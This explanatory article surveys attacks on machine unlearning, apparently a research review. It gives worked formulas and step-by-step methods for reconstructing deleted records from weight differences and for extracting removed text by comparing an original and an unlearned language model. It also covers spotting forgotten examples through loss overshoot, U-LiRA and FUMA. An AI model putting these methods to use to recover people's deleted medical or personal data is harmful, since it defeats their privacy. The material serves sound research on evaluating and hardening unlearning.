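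A classifier with several possible answers has a separate set of weights for each, and the bias gradients reveal the deleted record's label. For answer j, the bias gradient is the probability the original model gave to j, minus 1 if j is the label. Only the label's gradient can be negative, so the attacker picks the answer with the lowest gradient. If the hospital's model gave a patient the probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for a low, medium or high dose and the recorded dose was low, the bias gradients are (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05). If the recorded dose was high, they are (0.80, 0.15, −0.95).

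### Results on images and census records

To test the attack, Bertran and colleagues split each dataset into private and public halves, deleted private records one at a time, and retrained the model after each deletion. They compared each reconstruction with the deleted record by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Part of any match arises because people, or pictures of shoes, resemble one another, so they also tested two simple baselines. "Avg" always guesses the average of the public records, and "MaxDiff" guesses the public record for which the models' predictions before and after the deletion differ most.

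On income data from the American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas, the attack on ridge regression reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly, and it did nearly as well when the model used an embedding of random wave functions. Reconstructions were less exact for logistic regression and support vector machines (another kind of linear classifier), which require the Newton approximation, but many were still very similar to the originals. The attack beat both baselines in every test except those on support vector machines with the random embedding, where it did about as well as MaxDiff.

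The image tests covered handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR10). The attack beat both baselines on all three datasets, for three types of model. The advantage was clearest on CIFAR10, where a viewer can easily match many of the reconstructions to the original photographs. Images of digits or clothes on a plain background resemble one another more than the photographs do, which makes the baselines harder to beat. For tabular data, a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that every field is correct, because features with large values dominate the score.

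Most of these models predicted poorly. The ridge regressions explained only 28 to 35 percent of the variation in income, and the CIFAR10 models classified between 40 and 50 percent of new images correctly. The income models also leaked little on their own, as LiRA with 64 shadow models was barely better than guessing.

Simple models therefore reverse the usual pattern, in which larger models leak more because they can memorise more. A linear regression has too few weights to store individual people, but it has a single best solution, so retraining introduces no chance variation. When the attacker subtracts one version from the other, everything they have in common cancels out, and what is left comes from the deleted record.

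### Deep networks

A deep network has no single best solution, so two training runs on the same data end up with different weights. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a deleted image they could recover from the difference between a model's original and unlearned weights. Their attacker is the company that hosts the model, to which the developer uploads the original weights and later the unlearned ones. The attacker needs no public data and doesn't have to know the unlearning method.

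The attack treats the change in weights as a rough copy of the deleted image's gradient and searches for an image that would produce it:

1. Subtract the unlearned model's weights from the original model's.
2. Start with a dummy image and calculate its gradient in the original model.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between this gradient and the change in weights.
4. Adjust the pixels to raise the similarity, with a small penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels so that the image stays smooth.
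5. Repeat until the image stops improving.

Matching only the direction makes sense because the attacker doesn't know how large a step the developer took. The search also needs the image's label, which Hu and colleagues assume the attacker has. When they made the attack find the label as well, the results were similar, but the search took more computation.

The researchers trained a network on 80 percent of the data to represent a public pre-trained model, and fine-tuned it on the remaining 20 percent, which represented private data. They then deleted one private image. "Exact" unlearning here means repeating only the fine-tuning without that image. The approximate method calculates the image's gradient in the pre-trained model and adds a multiple of it back to the final weights.

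After approximate unlearning, the attack recovered images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 in which the main object was recognisable. It also worked on chest X-rays and on the 24 numbers in a German credit record. After exact unlearning, it could not clearly recover the images. This contrast is partly due to the test's design, since the approximate method changes the weights only by a multiple of the deleted image's gradient, which gives the attacker almost exactly the gradient that the search tries to match.

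Exact unlearning lost its advantage when the private training set had only eight images. Hu and colleagues could make out some of the objects after either exact or approximate unlearning. They scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. The average was 0.34 after exact unlearning and 0.32 after approximate unlearning, where zero means identical and the researchers considered images blurry from about 0.5. A training set this small is unrealistic for most purposes, but a developer might fine-tune a model on a handful of examples from one customer. More rounds of fine-tuning made recovery harder, especially after exact unlearning, probably because each round adds more randomness.

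Later tests support the finding for single images. In *UnlearnShield*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a larger network and a gradient-based unlearning method. The reconstructions were nearly identical to the deleted images, with an average LPIPS of 0.0135. However, unlearning methods that also train on the retain set mix the retained images' gradients into the parameter change. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) found that the plain attack works poorly against these methods, and that an attacker has to filter out the part of the change due to the retained data.

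Reconstruction is also harder in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. A deletion usually takes several rounds, which dilutes the signal from the deleted data. *DRAUN* (2025) still reconstructs deleted images, with the server as the attacker. For language models, *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs text deleted through approximate unlearning, using the model's weights from before and after. On the TOFU benchmark, it recovered between 61 and 96 percent of the deleted samples in full, depending on the model and the unlearning method.

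### Reconstruction without the weights

Researchers first reconstructed training records from updates that added data to a model. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) assumed an attacker who can only query the model. The attacker submits the same 100 images before and after the update and subtracts one set of outputs from the other. For a classifier with ten classes, this gives 1,000 numbers. A second neural network, trained by the attacker on 10,000 practice updates, uses these numbers to estimate the added image.

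When the update consisted of one CIFAR-10 image, the attack identified the image's class correctly 96 percent of the time. The reconstructed image had less than half the squared error of a random picture from the same class. But the developer in this test briefly trained the existing model on the new image alone, so the whole change came from that image. A full retraining after a deletion would add parameter changes unrelated to the deleted record. The attacker also has to know how the developer updates the model to practise the attack.

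Nearest-neighbour classifiers allow a much simpler attack that uses only queries. They store their training records and give each new input the label of the closest one, so each record determines the label for a region of possible inputs. When the developer deletes a record, the neighbouring records determine the labels in its region, and the model's answer changes wherever a neighbour has a different label. Gao and colleagues submit many images to the model before and after the deletion, keep those whose label changed, and take a majority vote on each pixel to estimate the deleted image. For example, if the images they keep are 1011, 1001 and 1110, where each digit is a black or white pixel, the vote gives 1011.

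The vote works because the deleted record sits at the centre of its region. Switching one pixel of any image in the region to match the record brings the image closer to the record, so it stays in the region. Each image that differs from the record at a given pixel can therefore be paired with one that matches it there, so at least half of all possible images in the region match the record at each pixel. This proof assumes that every record has its own label, so that the attacker can see the whole region.

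Gao and colleagues also tested the attack on messier, real data from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten symbols, using 30 languages as the labels. They deleted 100 symbols one at a time and reconstructed 40 of them. The classifier assigned the right language to 35 of those reconstructions. A similar vote using only the original model produced one reconstruction with the right language. The attack probably fails in many other cases because a neighbouring symbol comes from the same language, so the deletion does not change the classifier's answer and the region stays hidden.

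### Inferring only the label

For other models, an attacker who has only query access may be able to recover only the deleted record's label, which can still be sensitive if it is a diagnosis. Hu and colleagues start with random noise and adjust it until the original model is more than 99.9 percent confident that it belongs to a chosen class. They make ten such inputs per class and submit them to the unlearned model. The attacker guesses that the deleted record belonged to the class whose inputs show the largest drop in confidence.

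They tested this on STL-10 with about 50 training images per class. In each of ten tests, they deleted images from a different class. The table shows how many guesses were correct. Random guessing would get about one right.

| Share of the class deleted | Approximate unlearning | Exact unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (about five images) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50 percent | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
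| 100 percent | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With exact unlearning and only five deleted images, the attack predicted the same class in six of the ten tests, so its three correct predictions are weak evidence of a leak. Ten tests per setting is also a small sample.

Gao and colleagues got better results for single deletions followed by full retraining, but on much smaller datasets. They query the model from before and after the deletion with random inputs and choose the label whose average probability falls most. With logistic regression models, this method found the deleted label 93 percent of the time on 150 iris flowers, 97 percent on 178 wines and 87 percent on 569 breast tumours. The tumours have only two possible labels, so guessing would be right about half the time.

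They also considered an observer who knows everything about a person except the label. In the worked example above, that observer knows the feature value is 3. The original model predicts 7.41, and the new one predicts 7.00. The prediction moved away from the true label when the record was deleted, so the observer extends the line in the opposite direction, beyond 7.41 and towards 7.84. The formula is

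estimate = original prediction + λ × (original prediction − new prediction)

where λ sets how far to go. On data about house prices and the progression of diabetes, the best λ reduced the error by about 70 percent compared with the better of the two models' own predictions. Gao and colleagues chose λ with the true labels in hand, but they suggest that an attacker could estimate it from a similar dataset.

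### What limits these attacks

Bertran and colleagues' attack requires the exact weights of the model before and after the deletion, the embedding function, and public data from the same population. A hosting company or a business partner that receives every update would have the weights, but an ordinary user would not. The largest models they attacked had about 40,000 weights. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so it has 1.6 billion entries for a model of that size and would have 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion weights. Some methods avoid storing the Hessian, but the Newton approximation also assumes that retraining leads to a nearby minimum, which is unlikely when a large network is trained again from a random start.

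Deleting many records together offers more protection. In the linear case, the equation becomes

C (w_old − w_new) = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r_k x_k

where each r is the residual of one of the k deleted records. The attacker sees only the total, and the total can be misleading. Suppose the developer deletes records with feature values of 3 and −1, whose residuals are 0.84 and −0.42. The total is (2.94, 0.42), and dividing by the last entry gives a feature value of 7, which matches neither record. Records that the developer adds in the same update enter the total too, with a minus sign.

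The experiments on images show the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues deleted 128 CIFAR-10 images at once with the approximate method and show five reconstructions, which they chose because they were readable. When they deleted 8, 16 or 32 images from CIFAR-100, only a few reconstructions were good. Salem and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 added images, and on MNIST their results were only 5.5 percent better than using the average image of the correct digit.

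Batching protects people less if the attacker contributed some of the deleted records. Suppose a batch contains two records and one is the attacker's. The attacker knows that record's features and label, so they can calculate its residual from the new weights and subtract the record's contribution from the total. The other person's record is then as exposed as if the developer had deleted it alone. The subtraction requires C at its true scale, which the attacker can estimate from public data and the size of the training set.

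An attacker who can request deletions may be able to expose the data of people who never requested one. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks, someone who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by asking for those records to be deleted. The attack works even if the developer retrains perfectly after each deletion, although the same tasks can be done securely if nobody deletes anything. The result covers specially chosen tasks, so it doesn't show that ordinary models are this vulnerable, but it does show that perfect retraining doesn't always protect the people who remain in the data.

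## Extracting removed text by comparing two language models

A language model can write out passages from its training data, so an attacker can try to recover a removed passage by prompting the original model. This often fails because the model gets one word wrong and carries on with a different sentence. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, use the unlearned model to correct such errors. They give both models the opening of a removed passage and favour continuations that the removal made less likely. The attack needs each model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, and it works against exact unlearning. The final version of the paper appeared at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*.

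### Estimating what the forget set contained

Let p_old(t) be the probability that the original model gives to token t after the text so far, and p_new(t) the unlearned model's. Let q(t) be the probability that t comes next in the forget set itself. The attacker wants q but can see only the other two. Wu and colleagues assume that the original model is a blend of the unlearned model and the forget set's distribution:

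p_old(t) ∝ p_new(t)^(1−λ) × q(t)^λ

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the forget set shaped the original model. When λ is 0, the forget set had no influence, and when λ is 1, the original model reproduces q exactly.

The assumption is that unlearning works like fine-tuning in reverse. If the developer trained the unlearned model on the forget set, the model's probabilities would gradually move from p_new towards q, and at some point they should resemble the original model's. Real training may not follow this path, so the blend is only an approximation.

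Taking logarithms and solving for q gives, apart from a constant that is the same for every token,

log q(t) = log p_new(t) + w × [log p_old(t) − log p_new(t)], where w = 1/λ

The bracket measures how much less likely the token became after the removal, and w is called the guidance scale. At w = 1, the formula returns the original model's probabilities. A larger w continues past them in the same direction, much as Gao and colleagues estimated a deleted label by extending the line from the new prediction through the original one. Without logarithms, each token's score is

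score(t) = p_old(t)^w / p_new(t)^(w−1)

The attacker adds the token with the highest score to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a removed letter contains the sentence "My doctor prescribed lithium" and the attacker has the first three words. With w = 2, the score is the old probability squared, divided by the new one:

| Token | Original model | Unlearned model | Score |
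|---|---|---|---|
| A, "antibiotics" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| B, "lithium" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| C, "gravel" | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹³ | 10 |

The original model alone would pick A, which is a common way to end the sentence. But removing the letter made B five times less likely and A slightly more likely, so B scores higher than A. (The scores are not probabilities and can exceed 1, because only their order matters.)

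Token C shows what can go wrong. Neither model would ever write it, but its probability happened to fall by a factor of ten million, which gives it the highest score of all. Ratios between such tiny numbers are mostly noise. Wu and colleagues therefore keep a token only if the original model found it reasonably likely:

p_old(t) ≥ γ × (the highest p_old of any token)

With their usual γ of 0.00001, the cut-off in this example is 0.000003. C falls below it, so the attacker correctly picks B. The attack fails if the filter is too strict, since at γ = 1 only the original model's first choice would remain. Values of γ between 0.00001 and 0.001 generally worked well.

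### How much text the attack recovers

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Phi-1.5 and the larger Llama2-7B, on each of three datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning after leaving out a random tenth of the data. The datasets were MUSE, which consists of BBC news articles; TOFU, which consists of questions and answers about invented authors; and, as a more sensitive case, 1,000 medical notes that another AI model wrote about fictional patients. The table gives the share of removed passages that each method recovered exactly, meaning that the output contained every word of the true continuation in the right order.

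| Data and model | Unlearned model alone | Original model alone | Comparison of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.224 |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 0.013 | 0.384 | 0.438 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.070 | 0.120 |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 0.010 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| General biology, Phi-1.5 | 0.009 | 0.069 | 0.192 |
| General biology, Llama2-7B | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| Synthetic medical notes | 0 | 0.140 | 0.210 |

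The unlearned model alone reveals almost none of the removed text, so the retraining worked as intended. An attacker could already have prompted the original model, so the deletion increases what they can extract only by the difference between the last two columns. Among the 100 deleted medical notes, the deletion exposed seven patients in addition to the 14 whose notes could already be extracted from the original model.

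An exact match requires every token to be right, so a small improvement in per-token accuracy can make exact matches much more likely. If a model gets each token right 90 percent of the time, it completes a 20-token passage without error about 12 percent of the time. At 93 percent per token, that rises to about 23 percent.

Comparing the two versions also improved ETHICIST, a more elaborate attack on a single model, so a weak baseline does not seem to explain the gain. On Phi-1.5, ETHICIST alone recovered 7.3% of the TOFU answers, hardly more than plain prompting, and adding the comparison raised this to 15.3%. The comparison also helped on Mixtral-8x7B, a much larger model, where exact recovery on TOFU rose from 1.8% to 5.5%. Wu and colleagues also tested two defences, but these either barely reduced the extraction or badly damaged the model.

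Deleting many examples together offers little protection here, unlike in linear regression, because the attacker queries both language models about one passage at a time. The size of the forget set had only a minor effect on the results.

### Why memorisation shrinks the gain

Comparing the two models helps most when the original has partly memorised a passage. If the original learned nothing from the passage, both models give similar probabilities, so the comparison reveals little. If it memorised the passage completely, it already ranks the correct token first at every step, so there are no mistakes for the comparison to correct.

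The formula behaves the same way. More training on the forget set pushes λ towards 1, which lowers w = 1/λ towards 1, where the score is just the original model's probability. When Wu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on MUSE for longer, the advantage of the comparison gradually shrank, and the best w fell for both models. An attacker can still extract heavily memorised passages from the original model alone, so these passages are not safer.

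Memorisation does not explain every difference in the table. On the biology text, Llama2-7B alone recovered less than Phi-1.5 alone, yet it also gained less from the comparison. Part of the reason may be w, which the researchers set to 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B. These values worked well on MUSE when the researchers checked the output against the removed text. A real attacker can't make that check, but the same values also helped on the other datasets, so a rough guess may be good enough.

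### What the attacker already knows

The attacker in these tests starts with a lot of information. For the news and biology text, the attacker has the first half of each passage, and for TOFU, the whole question. Someone who has half of a news article can probably find the rest elsewhere. The medical test is more realistic because the attacker starts with details such as the patient's name, date of birth and date of visit, which an employer might know without knowing anything about the diagnosis. But the researchers trained that model for 11 passes over the data, compared with two or three in the main tests, so that it could learn the long notes.

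*TRACE* extracts removed text without being given its opening words. An attacker with the weights first lists the tokens whose embeddings changed during unlearning, since these are likely to occur in the removed text. The attacker then builds sentences from that list, one token at a time, and keeps the sentences whose perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) is low under the original model and much higher under the unlearned one.

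An attacker who sees only token probabilities has no such list and must search the whole vocabulary. In a test on news sentences with a model of 1.1 billion parameters, searching the whole vocabulary lowered exact recovery from 76 to 55 percent. The developer in that test used approximate unlearning, whereas after exact retraining, *TRACE* could rebuild only a small fraction of the removed samples in full. Knowing the opening therefore seems to matter most in the case Wu and colleagues studied.

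Vague prompts can be enough to extract details if the training data is narrow and repetitive. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it came from, using the same formula with w = 2 and a similar filter. The attack starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In". In 16 of 20 tests on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, an automated grader found that the attack had recovered several specific details, such as drug names or vote counts. These models had trained on many artificial documents about the same few false facts. A patient's record usually appears once, among many unrelated ones, so it would be much harder to find this way.

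An attacker might also find a suitable prompt first. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that a model's text outputs alone can reveal which questions a developer made it forget. The attack relies on changes in the model's behaviour around the suppressed answers, which a properly retrained model should not show.

### What "exact unlearning" means in these tests

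In Wu and colleagues' setup, the developer removes text by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the forget set. Both versions of the model start from the same pretrained weights and train with the same settings on mostly the same data, so the forget set accounts for much of the difference between them. If the removed text had been in the pretraining data, the developer would have to retrain the whole model from random weights, and the two versions would differ in many ways unrelated to the deletion. The text might also have appeared only once in an enormous dataset, which would leave less for the attacker to find.

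The best evidence on full retraining comes from much smaller models. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, trained one model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. They trained another from a new random start on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. The experiment represents adding data, but deleting the messages and retraining from scratch would produce the same pair of models.

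Researchers searched for phrases whose probability differed most between the two models. Given the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second, a phrase that occurs six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search that used only the model trained on the messages did not find the phrase among the top 10,000 results. Comparing the models also failed to find it when the attacker did not supply the first word. For a phrase that occurred only twice, the attacker had to supply almost all of it to recover the rest.

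Traces of a deletion can therefore survive two independent training runs, at least for repeated phrases. But both models were tiny by current standards, and one was a network suited to suggesting words on a phone. The result does not show whether someone could extract a passage after a developer repeats the pretraining of a modern LLM.

Approximate unlearning made Wu and colleagues' attack less effective. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, exact recovery rose from 0.070 to only 0.073 after gradient ascent, and to 0.090 when the developer also trained on the retain set. Gradient ascent had damaged the model's answers to unrelated questions, so the difference between versions reflected general damage as well as the missing text. *TRACE* recovers most of the removed text after similar methods, so approximate unlearning is not safer overall. However, the models in *TRACE* had trained for five passes and had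 probably memorised more, and its main attack also uses the weights.

The biology results provide little evidence about whether the attack can recover hazardous knowledge, even though the paper labels them WMDP. The passages come from ordinary research papers in general biology, which are in the part of that benchmark's data that a developer is meant to keep. Recovering them shows that the attack works on technical writing. The tests also don't measure whether the attack produces usable answers, which someone looking for dangerous knowledge would want rather than a paper's exact wording.

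### Who still has the old version

The attack is easiest against open-weight models. Wu and colleagues note that users often save earlier versions for fine-tuning, and anyone who has both sets of weights can compute every probability in the formula. Models that run on people's own devices create a similar problem because, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out, some users are slow to install updates.

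A company that hosts its model may also offer two versions at once. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), for example, compares the stable and preview releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It examines differences in writing style, such as how often each version uses tables, and does not try to extract training data. An attacker would need an interface that returns token probabilities, and the many other changes between two such releases could hide the effect of a deletion.

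If the company has already taken the original model offline, the attacker has to rely on saved probabilities. Wu and colleagues suggest that someone might have logged them during an earlier, failed extraction attempt. But such a log covers only the text tried at the time. In the example above, it would contain the original model's probabilities for what follows "antibiotics". Once the comparison picks "lithium", the attacker needs the probabilities for what follows that word and can no longer request them. An attacker could have logged several alternatives at each step, but the number of possible continuations grows quickly. A log is therefore more likely to reveal a single missing word, such as a drug's name, than a whole passage.

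## Identifying a forgotten example from the unlearned model alone

If a company replaces its model and nobody saved the old model's answers, an observer can study only the new one. In that case, exact unlearning protects the deleted record well, because the new model never trained on it and treats it like any other unseen record. Approximate unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the record and trains it to do worse on that record. If the developer overdoes this, the record stands out because the model performs unusually badly on it.

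### How unlearning overshoots

Let L_F(w) be the average loss on the forget set when the model's weights are w, and L_R(w) the average loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent repeats the update

w ← w + η ∇L_F(w)

where ∇L_F is the gradient of that loss and η is a small step size. Used alone, it tends to damage the rest of the model, so developers often use gradient difference instead, which tries to minimise

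L_R(w) − λ L_F(w)

Each step then lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set, and λ sets the weight given to forgetting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this combination a common approach and notes the two aims are hard to balance.

Neither objective has a natural end point, because the loss, −ln p, grows without limit as the probability p of the right answer approaches zero. The gradient with respect to the right answer's logit has size 1 − p, so it is weak while the model is still confident in that answer and close to its maximum by the time the model is wrong. The retain term protects other records but does not limit the forget loss.

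Suppose a hospital's model has a loss of 0.4 on one patient's record, and a model trained without the record would have a loss of 1.9. The developer unlearns the record by raising its loss but, with no such model to compare against, stops at 6.0. The loss on unseen records averages 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Model | Loss on the record | Probability of the right answer | Compared with unseen records |
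|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.2 standard deviations below average |
| Retrained | 1.9 | 0.15 | 0.2 below |
| Unlearned | 6.0 | 0.0025 | 8 above |

The attacker needs only the last row. To learn what loss is normal for unseen records, they can query the unlearned model with records that can't have been in its training data, such as those of patients admitted after training ended. A loss eight standard deviations above the average for those records is very unlikely to be chance.

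Too little forgetting is also detectable. If the developer had stopped at a loss of 1.0, the record's loss would still be two standard deviations below the average for unseen records, and only about one in 40 of those has a loss that low. A loss that is too low suggests that the record was in the training data, but not that anyone tried to remove it, since retained records also have low losses. A loss that is far too high points to a deletion, because ordinary training doesn't make a model worse on a record than if it had never seen it. The main alternative explanation is that the record is mislabelled or very odd.

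Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used the term "Streisand effect" for forgetting that makes the forgotten sample more noticeable. They criticised an earlier proposal to define forgetting by how much the loss changes, which they said could have this effect. They also described a digit-recognition system that has to forget the number 9 and responds by labelling every 9 at random from 0 to 8. The system may still hold information about nines and merely suppress it in the output. The random answers also suggest that nines were removed, since a model that had never seen a 9 would probably mistake most of them for similar digits, such as 4 or 7.

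### Measuring too much and too little

*MUSE*, a language-model benchmark by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), includes a score for errors in both directions. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on BBC news articles published after the model's release, applied eight approximate methods to remove about a third of the text, and tested whether a membership attack could tell the removed articles from similar ones the model hadn't been trained on. The attack, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least likely tokens in a passage, because a model rarely gives a very low probability to any word in a text it was trained on.

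The leakage score compares the attack's AUC on the unlearned model with its AUC on a retrained one:

PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

Here the AUC is the chance that a removed article looks *less* familiar to the model than an unseen one. An AUC near 0 is as revealing as one near 1, because the removed articles then nearly always look more familiar. The goal is a score near zero. A large negative score means the model forgot too little, and a large positive score means it forgot too much. The other AUCs in the table follow from the retrained model's AUC, which was 0.47.

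| Model or method | PrivLeak | Implied AUC | Score on questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −99.8% | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 0.47 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2% | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 108.1% | 0.98 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping outputs on retained text close to the original's | −96.1% | 0.02 | 44.8 |

Articles that were almost perfectly recognisable as training data became almost perfectly recognisable as forgotten after unlearning with gradient difference. Keeping the outputs on retained text close to the original model's did almost nothing to hide that the forgotten articles had been training data. Plain gradient ascent has the best privacy score of the eight methods, but only because it destroyed the model. The model could no longer answer any questions about the retained articles, so its poor performance on the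 forgotten ones did not single them out.

All eight methods also missed the target on a second test, which removed the Harry Potter books. Seven of them scored between −24 and −58 percent, which Lee and colleagues classify as too little forgetting. That label is doubtful for the methods that had wiped out all knowledge of the books. If the removed books and the unseen comparison texts differ in style, the retrained model's AUC won't be 0.5, and a broken model will get a poor score for a reason unrelated to memory.

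### Stopping at the right moment

One remedy is to let the unlearning overshoot and then go back. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, do this with a method called SCRUB, which trains a copy of the original model to disagree with it on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. They call the extra step rewinding:

1. Save a copy of the model after every pass of unlearning.
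2. Collect unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set. If the forget set contains only pictures of dogs, use other pictures of dogs.
3. When the unlearning ends, measure the final model's error on these unseen examples.
4. Go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

Suppose the final model misclassifies 20 percent of unseen dogs and 70 percent of the forgotten ones. If the saved copies misclassified 0, 8, 22, 45 and 70 percent of the forgotten dogs, the developer would keep the third, whose error is closest to 20 percent. The developer uses the error on unseen dogs to estimate how often a retrained model would misclassify the forgotten ones, because retraining is impractical.

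In a test that removed 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class, a simple attack told forgotten images from unseen ones with 65.3 percent accuracy before any unlearning. SCRUB alone raised this to 78.0 percent. Rewinding lowered it to 58.7 percent, close to the 54.0 percent for a retrained model. In the three other settings tested, SCRUB had not raised the error on the forgotten images too far, and rewinding changed nothing. Kurmanji and colleagues found rewinding most useful for small forget sets. When most of a class stays in the training data, the model still recognises that class well, so a high error on a few of its members stands out.

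Rewinding matches only the average error of the forget set, so the error on an individual record can still be far from what it would be if the model had never seen that record. For example, models that never saw a particular easy photograph are still about 99 percent confident in the right label, but the unlearned model is only 92 percent confident. A single threshold for all images would miss this difference, because 92 percent is ordinary for unseen photographs in general, even though it is very low for this one.

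Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack called U-LiRA that makes this comparison for each example separately. It adapts LiRA, the membership attack in the onion-effect experiments, by making the shadow models that trained on the example unlearn it. One bell curve then describes the confidence of these models in the right label, and another describes that of models that never saw the example. The attacker first rescales each confidence p as log(p/(1 − p)). If o is the rescaled confidence of the real model, then

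P(forgotten) = N_F(o) / [N_F(o) + N_U(o)]

where N_F and N_U are the heights at o of the curves for forgotten and unseen. Suppose the shadow models that unlearned the photograph are typically 90 percent confident, those that never saw it 99 percent, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the rescaled axis. The real model's 92 percent is then about 9,000 times as likely under the first curve as under the second.

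Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image networks on CIFAR-10 and ran every unlearning method 40 times on each network, removing 200 images per run. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a simpler attack that applies one rule to all images were both right about 78 percent of the time. Against the two best methods, the simpler attack fell below 55 percent, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The simpler attack alone would therefore suggest that the images were nearly safe. Every method also left some forgotten images easier to identify than before.

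They then fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 handmade ones. The handmade examples were random strings, invented private facts such as a person's salary, and false answers to simple questions. U-LiRA's accuracy on the private facts and false answers stayed at 80 percent or more throughout unlearning. The random strings, however, were hardest to identify after two passes of unlearning, became easier from the third, and by the tenth were as easy to identify as before unlearning.

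Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this by stopping the unlearning of each random string separately. They dropped a string as soon as the model did as badly on it as models that had never seen it. The attack was still more than 75 percent accurate, because the model kept getting worse on many strings after they had been dropped. The researchers think the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string, so unlearning one affected the rest. If they are right, separate stopping rules can't protect a group of similar records that a developer removes together.

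An ordinary attacker is unlikely to run U-LiRA, because it requires knowledge of the training and unlearning procedures, access to similar data, and many unlearned models (2,400 in the PaLM 2 test alone). Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* that the strongest attacks of this type often take more computation than retraining the target model. They are therefore more useful for checking an unlearning method before release. Du and colleagues extended this approach with U-LiRA+, which tests the most vulnerable texts instead of a random selection.

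The figures from MUSE, rewinding and U-LiRA date from 2023 and 2024 and are for image networks and language models that are now far out of date, so they are a poor guide to how exposed a record in a current model would be. Researchers have since moved from asking whether a known forget set stands out on average to asking whether an attacker can pick out a single forgotten item, which depends heavily on what the attacker can see.

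### Finding one forgotten question among thousands

Deepak and colleagues designed a test of this kind, called FUMA (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks), presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025. They made 258 unlearned versions of Llama-2 7B, most of which had unlearned a single question and its answer. The attacker gets one of these models and five questions, without the answers or the original model, and has to identify which question the developer removed.

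The questions come from two collections: TOFU, which covers invented authors who appear only in the model's fine-tuning data, and RWKU, which covers 200 real public figures who appear in its pretraining data. The four decoys can be about anyone in the easier version of the test, but in the harder version they are about the same person as the removed question. The researchers describe four unlearning methods but used gradient difference for all the experiments because it worked best.

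They changed the model through LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a network while its original weights stay frozen. The table shows how often each attack's first choice was right. The results cover 101 of the models, except those for the text attack, which cover the 71 that had unlearned a TOFU question.

| Attack | Decoys about anyone | Decoys about the same person |
|---|---|---|
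| Random guessing | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers and picks the strangest case | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Loss on several generated answers | 0.227 | 0.207 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.405 | 0.346 |
| Gradient in the adapter divided by gradient in the other weights | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The first three attacks use only the model's inputs and outputs and do little or no better than chance. The last two need the weights. For each candidate question, the attacker calculates how much a small change in the weights would change the loss. Comparing this sensitivity in the adapter with that in the rest of the network identifies the removed question almost every time.

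The ratio also works with many more candidates. With 1,000 questions, it ranked the right one first 98 percent of the time, whereas the loss attack was never right with 50 or more candidates. The researchers then replaced the short list with the whole RWKU collection of 2,878 questions. The attack ranked the 200 people, kept the top three, and then ranked all the questions about those three. It found the removed question in 27 of 30 models.

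### A bump in the loss

Loss performed poorly in FUMA, but in MUSE a loss-based attack separated forgotten articles almost perfectly after unlearning with gradient difference. A likely reason is that the MUSE attacker has the full text of each article. The FUMA attacker has only the question, and unlearning mainly raised the loss on the answer.

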